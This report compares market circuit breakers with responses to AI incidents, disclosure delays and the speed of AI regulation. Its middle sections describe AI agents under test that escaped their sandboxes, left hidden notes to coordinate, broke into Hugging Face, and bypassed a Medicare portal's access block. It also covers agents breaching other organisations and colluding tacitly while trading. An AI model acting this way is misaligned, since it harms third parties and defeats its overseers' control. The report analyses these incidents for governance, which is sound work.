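### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

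People had time to watch the best-known crash but hardly any time to act. It began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts on the S&P 500 share index worth about $50,000 each. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the official account by the two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures, and analyses the trading records of more than 15,000 accounts.

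At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a target of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. That rule is sensible if high volume means many people want to buy, but that afternoon fast traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding buyers who meant to keep them.

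The 16 most active middleman accounts normally did about a third of the trading, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the halt, they sold about 2,000 contracts while prices fell further. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between prices and these traders' holdings was the same during the crash as on the three days before it. A regulator who tested each of their programs separately might have found nothing wrong.

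By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were left, less than 1% of the number that morning. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading for five seconds. The exchange had designed it to act when a chain of waiting sell orders would push the price down too far. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The market reopened with an auction at 2:45:33, and prices steadied and soon began to rise.

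The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause. It sold the other 40,000 in less than six minutes afterwards, more than twice as fast, while the price was rising. The size of the sale therefore can't explain the crash by itself. Buyers came back after the pause. The five-second pause was too short for people to discuss anything, but it let buy orders build up before the next trade.

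Shares had no pause that covered every exchange, and many of them fell furthest after futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges cancelled those trades. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. The contrast suggests that the pause in futures trading helped, but it was not the only difference between the two markets, because E-mini futures trade in one place and shares trade in many.

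### Seconds to halt, years to revise

The halt was quick because the exchange had chosen the trigger and the length of the pause beforehand. Everything that required people to agree took much longer:

| Response | Date | Time since the selling began |
|---|---|---|
| Futures trading halts | 6 May 2010 | 13 minutes |
| Regulators publish preliminary findings | 18 May 2010 | 12 days |
| SEC approves pauses for individual shares | June 2010 | About five weeks |
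| Regulators publish their full report | 30 September 2010 | Almost five months |
| Price bands for shares begin as a pilot | April 2013 | Almost three years |
| SEC makes the price bands permanent | April 2019 | Almost nine years |

The argument about causes also lasted for years. The data company Nanex denied that the fund's program had pushed prices down. In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders he meant to cancel, which they said had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year.

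The SEC approved the first pauses before this argument was settled. A circuit breaker responds to a falling price whatever the cause, so people can agree on one before they agree on a diagnosis, which is a large advantage when the diagnosis takes five years. Ignoring the cause can also be a weakness, because a pause of a few seconds may suit a mechanical failure but be useless against bad news. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if a major news event caused the next fall.

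### The record of circuit breakers

CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that under the rule of June 2010, a share that moved by 10% within five minutes stopped trading for five minutes on every American exchange. On 29 June the rule halted trading in Citigroup after a single trade at $3.31, when the shares had been trading at about $3.80. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trade. Fortune's *Circuit breakers yes but how about the market breakers* (2010) counted the halt as a success, but it was also a false alarm, because one mistaken trade had stopped all trading in the shares.

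The price bands that replaced this rule handle such mistakes better. They prevent trades at more than a set percentage above or below a reference price that moves with the market (Moise, 2023), so they would have blocked the Citigroup trade. Trading pauses for five minutes only if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Regulators learned from experience and improved the rule, much as Holling recommended for forests, but it took them almost three years.

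The bands performed worst on 24 August 2015, when share prices fell sharply at the opening. They caused 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of them in just 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper. That morning nearly half of the underlying shares had not opened on the New York Stock Exchange, partly because of other safeguards, so traders could not tell what many baskets were worth. Late openings can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund that held Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, although all its shares had opened on time.

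The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares three funds that track the S&P 500. One of them halted twice, and between the halts, the gap between its best buying and selling prices was more than 250 times its usual size. The gaps for the other two were about six times the usual size. The halts may have made trading in the first fund worse, or the fund may have halted because trading was already bad, and the consultants who did the analysis called it exploratory. Either way, each halt followed a rule that looked sensible for one security but caused difficulty when applied to hundreds of securities whose prices depended on one another.

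In London, trading halts seem to have had a better effect on other shares. *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (Brugler and Linton, 2014) concludes that a halt may not improve trading in the halted share but can keep trouble from spreading to other shares when the market is falling.

China's experience was much shorter. After a crash in 2015, its regulators asked for public comments in September on a market-wide circuit breaker, which came into force on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the main index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would end trading for the day. Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that on 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% limit at 1:33 p.m. On 7 January it reached them at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so the second halt came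 about a minute after trading had resumed. The regulators suspended the rule from the next day, so after almost four months of preparation it was in force for only four trading days.

The US market-wide circuit breaker stops trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. It is a revised version of a 1988 rule that had halted the market only once before 2020. In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, it halted trading four times in ten days. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices were more volatile just after each reopening, but that the halts encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen most. It concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market.

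South Korea's circuit breaker stops share trading for 20 minutes if the main index falls by 8% and stays there for a minute. On 29 July 2026 it halted the market for the eighth time that year, as investors who doubted that spending on AI would pay off sold chip makers' shares, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026) reports that the breaker halted trading again on 15 October, when the index still closed 7.57% down. An emergency limit reached about once a month may no longer suit the market. The limit has not changed, but two chip makers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, now carry great weight in the index.

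South Korea also has a milder measure, the "sidecar", which suspends program trading linked to index futures and leaves ordinary trading open. Thailand's exchange did something similar after an 8% fall on 4 March 2026. It asked its members not to use automatic trading programs for the rest of the day once the market had reopened, according to MGR Online's *ตลท.สั่งหยุดการซื้อขายหลักทรัพย์ชั่วคราวก่อนปิดตลาดภาคเช้า หลังหุ้นไทยร่วง 117 จุด* (2026). Such measures can restrict automated trading while people continue to trade if the exchange can tell which orders come from programs.

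### The magnet effect

A circuit breaker can also cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. Suppose the market has dropped 6% and will halt at 7%. An investor who might need to sell within the next 15 minutes has a reason to sell now, and if many investors do this, the drop reaches 7% sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled how the approach of a trading halt affects prices. Investors can't adjust their holdings during a halt when news arrives, so fewer of them want to hold many shares as one approaches, and the price has to fall until someone else is willing to hold them. To test the model, they used E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the American market was from its nearest limit. As the distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose and large falls became more likely. Vereckey,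 in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from Chen's business school, adds that volatility rose at an increasing rate near the limit.

These findings fit the magnet effect but do not prove it. Markets approach a limit on days when something has gone wrong, and volatility would be high on those days even without a circuit breaker. China's experiment partly avoids this problem because Jian and colleagues compared the four days with a breaker to an earlier period without one. Sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached the limit while the breaker was in force, but not as it approached the same level in the earlier period. However, they found no such effect on ordinary volatility or on the direction of prices, and four days is a very small sample.

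There is also evidence against circuit breakers. The World Federation of Exchanges, whose members run them, found that traders hold back just before a halt, according to Global Trading. *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers* (Magnani and Munro, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which halts could make behaviour worse when participants had poor information about the true state of the market. The time to think that a halt provides is of little use if people learn nothing during it.

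Chen recommends setting limits wide enough that ordinary bad news does not trigger them. On this view, China's 5% limit was too tight, because its market moves more than America's even in normal times. He also thinks regulators should look for direct signs that trading has broken down, and says there were no obvious ones as the American market neared its limit in March 2020. Relying on such signs would avoid needless halts, but a breakdown is harder to define than a 7% fall. If an official has to judge whether trading has broken down, the circuit breaker loses most of its speed.

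### Taking away the reward for speed

Halts leave traders with an incentive to be fast. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose removing that incentive. Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share at $10.00, and news arrives that makes it worth $10.05. The dealer tries to cancel the offer while nine other firms try to buy at the old price. If all ten are equally fast and the exchange handles messages one at a time, another firm buys the share first nine times out of ten, and the dealer loses five cents. Dealers cover these losses by offering everybody slightly worse prices. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, in the days before the flash crash, prices rose in the second after the fastest traders bought more than they sold, which fits the theory.

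Competition does not eliminate the profit from being fastest. Budish and colleagues studied moments when the prices of E-mini futures and a fund tracking the same index briefly diverged. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. Firms' heavy spending on faster connections had only raised the speed they needed to win.

Their remedy is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, say 100 milliseconds, and then fills them together at a single price. The order of arrival within the interval doesn't matter, so a head start helps only if the news comes at the very end:

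share of news for which a head start matters = head start ÷ length of interval

A firm a tenth of a millisecond faster than the dealer would gain from one piece of news in a thousand. Even then, it would have to outbid the other fast firms, which would push the price toward the share's new value.

IEX, an American exchange that opened in 2016, uses 38 miles of coiled cable to delay incoming orders by 350 microseconds. It does not delay its own updates to orders whose prices follow the wider market, so those prices have already moved when a fast trader's order arrives. If IEX delayed these updates too, fast traders would keep their advantage. The delay does not protect ordinary orders in this way.

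*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured these races using 43 days of messages from the London Stock Exchange. The messages included failed attempts, whereas ordinary market data show only the winner of a race. A typical large share had about one race a minute, and many races were over within 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms had more than 80% of both the wins and the losses. By the paper's estimate, ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by about 17%.

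Even so, few exchanges have adopted batch auctions for ordinary trading, and Taiwan's exchange switched from auctions every few seconds to continuous trading in 2020. Exchanges earn money by selling fast connections and data, so they have little reason to adopt batch auctions voluntarily. Auctions every 100 milliseconds would not put people back in control either, since that interval is still much shorter than the grandmaster's 650 milliseconds. And buyers could still have run out in the flash crash, because the selling that led to it lasted 13 minutes, long enough for thousands of auctions.

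### Traders that learn

Most of the programs in these studies followed rules written by their designers, but newer programs learn their own. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put learning programs into a simulated market and found that they came to trade less aggressively against one another, which kept their profits high, without communicating or being instructed to cooperate. Sometimes each program had learned to punish rivals that traded too much. In noisier markets, the programs had instead all wrongly learned that aggressive trading is unprofitable.

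This would never trigger a circuit breaker, because the price does not jump. People who trade with these programs get slightly worse prices, possibly for years. Regulators would have to find the problem by studying profits and trading patterns, which is slow work for people, and there is no obvious threshold at which to stop anything.

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) gave language models roles such as value investor or market maker in another simulated market. The models followed their assigned strategies even when doing so lost money, and he warns that many models might respond in the same way to the same news. This is the crowding that Johnson and colleagues described, but here the cause would be firms using the same few models rather than the simplicity of the programs. Both studies are simulations, so they show what could happen in a real market but not how often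 it does.

### Why halts suit markets better than AI agents

Circuit breakers work as well as they do partly because an exchange can often undo what happened before the halt. A trade changes who owns what in a set of records, and the exchange can usually change it back, but not always. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally switched on old software that bought and sold about 150 stocks for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Few of the prices moved far enough to cause a halt, and exchanges cancelled the trades in only six of the stocks. An AI agent's bad purchase may also be hard to reverse, since the seller will want to keep the money, and if the agent publishes somebody's medical records, nobody can undo the disclosure.

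Knight's case also shows how much depends on controls inside each firm. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. An SEC rule already required brokers to check their own orders against preset limits, and the SEC later fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. The equivalent for AI agents is runtime enforcement, which is software that checks each action before it takes effect. Like a price band, it can refuse a bad action and let the rest continue, but someone must first define which actions are bad.

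Exchanges are also chokepoints. All trading in a listed American share goes through venues or brokers that the SEC supervises, so one rule can stop it everywhere. In May 2010, the New York exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rules while other exchanges carried on. Exchanges did not have to pause together until the June rule. By contrast, agents' actions do not pass through any single place. The company that runs the model sees the agent's instructions, a bank sees its payments, and a website's operator sees its visits, but none of them could halt everything the agent does.

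A stock market can be stopped safely because it closes every night anyway, and people still own their shares while it is closed. But an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system may do more damage by stopping than by finishing. Its operator would have to identify in advance the steps after which the agent can safely stop, and have it pause only there.

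## How quickly people noticed and answered AI incidents, and how quickly AI rules changed

No central body can watch everything AI agents do the way an exchange's staff can watch every trade, so a problem may go unnoticed for weeks. During 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into other organisations' computers without permission. The companies and governments involved have published enough dates to break much of the response lag into stages.

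| Incident in 2026 | Action | First detected | Public disclosure | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Subpoena in late August, lawsuit on 16 November |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August, by OpenAI | Late September | Portal offline on 15 September, hearing on 6 October |
| Three organisations hit during Anthropic's tests | From April | 24 July, by Anthropic | 30 July | None reported |
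| European Commission | By 22 October | 22 October, by the Commission | 19 November | Some systems taken offline |

The attack on the Commission differs from the others because people directed it, using an AI tool. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* reports that the Commission detected an intrusion on 22 October and began countermeasures once it confirmed, four days later, that this was an attack. It told the public about the attack four weeks after detecting the intrusion, the same day Politico broke the story. The Commission also receives incident reports from AI companies, so even an institution that expects others to report promptly can be slow to disclose an attack on itself.

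### Hugging Face: two weeks of warning

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models, running as agents, could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other organisations, to look for material that would help them with the tests. They took 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or about one every 22 seconds (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*). They went from a first foothold to control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The attack moved too fast for people to deliberate usefully about it while it was going on.

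People did have time to act beforehand. According to OpenAI, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store in mid-May and had used it to reach the internet by 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the security tests. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the tests.

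That alert came two weeks before the attack, about as much notice as the researchers at Peter Lake had of their algal bloom. Those researchers had decided beforehand which readings would make them stop adding nutrients, but OpenAI's staff had to judge on the spot whether odd behaviour in a test was serious, and they judged wrongly. A rule that any unauthorised internet access ends the test would have required them to stop it in May.

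The next chance came on 4 July, when the agents' activity overloaded the software store. The next day staff found that agents had taken control of the store and shut it down within hours. They then removed a shared password, blocked the route the agents had used and restarted the tests on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had found another way to leave notes. This was single-loop learning, because the staff corrected a fault but kept the assumption that such a store was safe to give to agents. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating, although another team had seen it in May.

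Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about its internal systems led OpenAI to some stolen Hugging Face credentials, and it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had used them, so on 20 July the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI blocked the test that day, reported shutting down all work on the family of models involved by 23 July, and stopped training and running the main model on 25 July. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to recognise its own agents, and five more days to stop them completely.

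The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis on 26 August. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The independent evidence therefore covers what the agents did that week, but not the decision of 27 June or the search that ended on 20 July. Outsiders depend mostly on OpenAI's account for those two events, though that account is more believable because it is unflattering to OpenAI.

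### The Medicare portal: 88 days

In June, an OpenAI agent was researching Australian medical spending in an internal test. When a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, the agent bypassed the restriction. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. The government called the impact minor.

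Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the delays day by day, based on documents the government released in November. The incident took place early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in America.

| Stage | Australian dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI has recorded it but not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
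| OpenAI's email lies unread | 10 to 11 September | 1.5 |
| The agency checks the flaw and takes the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 |

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but may have noticed it somewhat earlier, which would move days from the first row to the second. Either way, the company accounts for 83 of the roughly 88 days. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, spent most of its share finding the email and testing whether the flaw was real. Its executives deliberated for less than a day about the effects of taking the portal offline, and did so at 6 p.m. on the day their staff confirmed the flaw.

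OpenAI attributed its month of silence to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false report would have wasted the agency's time. But after reading the email, the agency's staff confirmed the flaw within four days, including a weekend. OpenAI had also sent its warning to a mailbox that the public uses to report security problems.

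The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until 19 September. That day, a ministerial adviser asked whether anyone had told the institute, adding that people would later ask when it was told. The delay did little damage because the portal was already offline. It could have been serious if the agent had also entered other systems, because the people responsible for them would have lost more than a week to respond.

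Part of the delay in telling the public was the government's choice. On 18 September the agency's head of information security said he would try to get OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. The prime minister announced the breach in late September, and a hearing followed on 6 October, 110 days after the act.

### One disclosure led to others

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching billions of old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic began a similar search of its security test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all those tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations. It notified its testing partner and the organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July.

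IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that the earliest of these cases dated from April and that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The evidence had been in Anthropic's own records for up to three and a half months, and people found it within two days of looking. Anthropic stopped the tests on the day it began looking and told the public six days after identifying the incidents. Nothing in this timeline suggests that slow discussion was to blame.

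Public disclosure is also useful apart from accountability, because when one company describes a failure, others learn what to search for. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta also reported in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, reported an incident from its own testing on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If OpenAI had said nothing in July, some of these cases might still be unknown.

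Outsiders made another incident public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that on 4 September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts that AI agents had left on a German website for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents were involved and that it had not told the public. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, so counting daily edits would have been enough to raise an alarm, but the site was almost abandoned and probably nobody was counting them.

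### Incidents that nobody has counted

Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, has collected 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which AI agents caused harm that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure as 70 days. Only 12% of the reports named the exact model and version, and 24% fully explained the cause.

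A list like this contains only incidents that somebody discovered and published, so it is missing recent incidents that take a long time to discover. Suppose incidents begin at a steady rate, and half are discovered after 30 days and half after 300. A list covering 15 months would include about 93% of the quick cases but only 34% of the slow ones, and its average lag would be about 102 days when the true average was 165. OpenAI and Anthropic's reviews raise the measured lag for now, because they added a batch of old cases. On balance, 70 days is more likely to be too low than too high, because many incidents may never appear on the list.

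The number of incidents is just as uncertain. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI on 16 November, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That is more than Manifold found across the whole industry, although the two counts may use different definitions. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

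### Who has to tell whom

Companies could keep these incidents private for so long partly because few laws required them to disclose them. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American legislation required OpenAI to do so. Since January 2026, a California law on advanced AI has required companies to report some incidents to the state, but mostly those involving death, injury or a risk of catastrophe.

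The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act sets deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Fortune gives the 15-day limit and a two-day limit for the most severe cases, while The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives the five-day and 15-day limits.

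These deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident. If a five-day rule had applied to the Medicare breach, Australia would have heard about it by 17 August, 24 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. A duty to report therefore needs a duty to monitor, since a company that monitors less would otherwise have less to report.

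The Next Web points out that thousands of posts on a dormant website fit none of the categories cleanly, since there was no security breach and no measurable harm. Reports under the code go to officials and don't have to be made public. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had reported the website incident, but would not say when.

Older and broader laws sometimes worked better. Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, describes a breach reported to Spain's data-protection agency in which an AI agent allegedly gained access to personal data. Since 2018, European law has required organisations to report such breaches within 72 hours of learning of them, whether the intruder is a person or a program. California's lawsuit also needed no new rule, because it rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law and the centuries-old doctrine of public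 nuisance. The state sued about four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years.

OpenAI produced its own disclosure rules much faster. It promised them on 5 September, and by 18 September press reports quoted deadlines of six working days for incidents "ready for disclosure" and 12 for those that needed a minor investigation. However, OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, and the time it spent getting ready was the problem in the Medicare case. It can also change the rules whenever it likes.

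### How fast capabilities have changed

How fast AI capabilities change is harder to measure than how fast AI systems act. The best-known attempt is METR's "time horizon". METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

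The horizon's doubling time depends on where the series starts. METR's figures from January 2026 imply a doubling time of 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

Estimates for single models are even less certain. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks, and few were long enough to show its limits. When METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March, it could report only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. METR now warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.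 Regulators who wanted to know how fast the best models were improving in 2026 were therefore relying on a test that could no longer measure those models reliably.

The simple model of delayed correction described earlier limits the response lag to 1.44 doubling times. If some harm grew exactly in step with the time horizon, authorities would have 128 days to respond at the fastest of METR's rates and 283 days at the slowest. A model that can work for twice as long doesn't necessarily do twice the damage. But even if it did, uncertainty about the rate would leave it unclear whether an eight-month procedure was fast enough, since eight months is within the 283-day limit but not the 128-day one.

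### How fast the rules changed

Some recent AI rules have taken years, and one took eight months:

| Rule | Proposed | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| The Act's duties for high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | More than 6½ years |
| EU "Omnibus" amendment to the Act | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
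| Illinois law on AI in employment | February 2023 | January 2026 | Almost 3 years |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | Almost 2 years |

Lawmakers planned much of this delay. The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act about three months after it was introduced. The act requires developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The governor negotiated changes and signed it in December 2025, and companies then had another year before it took effect. Illinois's law, which forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate, took effect 17 months after the governor signed it. The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, but the Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.

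Waiting periods give companies time to comply and regulators time to hire. But they also add to the response lag, and legislators could shorten them without cutting any debate. At a doubling time of four months, three doublings would occur during the year that New York gave companies.

The Omnibus suggests that the EU's procedures alone don't explain its slowness. The same Parliament and member governments that needed more than three years for the Act amended it in eight months, mainly to postpone duties due to begin in August 2026. Amending a law is a smaller job than writing one, and the technical standards that companies were meant to follow were late. But politicians also had a reason to hurry, because the deadline was approaching and businesses wanted relief from it. The amendment also banned AI-generated intimate imagery from December 2026 (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus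 on AI Enters Into Force*), which shows that lawmakers could add a prohibition quickly when enough of them wanted one.

The postponement probably made little difference to that summer's incidents. The duties for high-risk systems depend on a system's purpose, such as sorting job applicants, and the agents were running in tests inside the companies. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Most of the Act's duties apply to products on the European market, so it is doubtful how far they apply to a model that causes damage before it is for sale.

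The White House responded even faster. On 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, the American president and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. The Associated Press (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but no court can enforce it. The signatories agreed quickly partly because they left out the penalties and definitions that legislatures spend years arguing over.

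### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Gary Marchant, an American legal scholar, gave the standard account of the pacing problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). He attributed the problem to laws that often rest on a fixed picture of a changing technology, and to a slowdown in the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them.

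*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) graphs AI capabilities as an exponential curve and oversight as a straight line. In the AI Act's history, oversight instead stayed unchanged for years, increased substantially in 2024 and was partly scaled back in 2026. Marchant's first cause fits this record better than his second, because the EU's institutions showed they could act quickly when they chose to adopt a delay.

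Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) support the first cause in detail in *Regulating AI Agents*. They argue that the Act's design assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each duty belongs to an identifiable company. Agents strain all three assumptions. In one example, Anthropic had a model run a vending machine in its office. An improved version did much better there, but the same system lost more than $1,000 in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. This would have been hard to predict from an inspection before the sale, because the result depended on who was using the machine.

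Regulating earlier runs into a dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The history of the AI Act shows both sides of the dilemma. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them late in the negotiations, after such models had become important. The delay improved the law in one respect, because an Act passed within a year would have lacked the rules under which the Commission now receives incident reports from OpenAI. But the Act was finished before agents were in wide use, and by 2026 companies were already building their work around agents.

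Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, favor acting early. They compare AI to an epidemic, in which closing borders helps most before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. The case for strong measures can therefore weaken as the evidence improves. The comparison works well when the source of harm spreads and nobody can recall it, as with published model files. It works less well for a fault in a model that runs on one company's servers, because the company can still correct the fault later if it discovers it.

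Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can easily reverse and to keep checking whether those decisions were right. Holling was giving forest managers similar advice at about the same time. This advice shifts the question from when to regulate to how easily a rule can change afterwards.

### Rules that contain means of revision

Kolt and colleagues looked for such means in four prominent frameworks:

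| Framework | Means of revision |
|---|---|
| US AI Risk Management Framework, 2023 (voluntary) | Regular review with public comment |
| China's measures on generative AI, 2023 | Interim, with a broader law in draft |
| US executive order on AI, 2023 | The president can change or revoke it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Delegated and implementing acts, technical standards, code of practice |

The executive order was the easiest to revise because a president could change it alone in a day, but a president could also revoke it just as quickly. President Trump did so in January 2025, about 15 months after President Biden had issued it. The AI Act is much harder to amend, but legislators moved some details out of the main text. For example, the Commission can use a delegated act to add a use of AI to the list of high-risk uses, and the change takes effect unless Parliament or the member governments object,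 normally within three months. In this two-level arrangement, legislators set the aims and officials keep the list up to date.

Kolt and colleagues found that none of the four frameworks specifies what information should lead to a change. The AI Act lists factors that the Commission must weigh, including evidence of past harm, but sets no level of harm at which it must act. Kolt and colleagues don't see this as simply a defect, because a rule written to cover every contingency would soon be out of date. That is a fair point about the content of rules, but a vague trigger for reopening a rule leaves officials free to do nothing. Alaska's fishery managers also use judgement, but they can compare the number of fish with a target.

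Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the institutions would notice problems in time anyway. The Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the Commission's AI Office, so it can be unclear who should handle an agent that one company built on another's model. Regulators also lack technical staff and examine systems only occasionally. If so, faster procedures for amending the list would help little, because the people using them would have too little information.

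McCray, Oye and Petersen studied this combination of review and information in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010), a survey of American environmental, health and safety rules. They called a rule "planned adaptation" if its makers had committed in advance to reviewing it and had arranged to gather new evidence for the review. They found few clear examples. Agencies more often revised their rules after a crisis or a lawsuit, or left them alone.

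One of the better examples is the American limit on fine particles in the air. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the limit every five years, with advice from a standing scientific committee. When the EPA first set a limit for the smallest particles in 1997, the evidence was disputed, so the government paid for a research programme to settle the main uncertainties before the next review. The legal deadline and the good evidence made revision more likely, but the EPA did not finish that review until 2006, nine years later.

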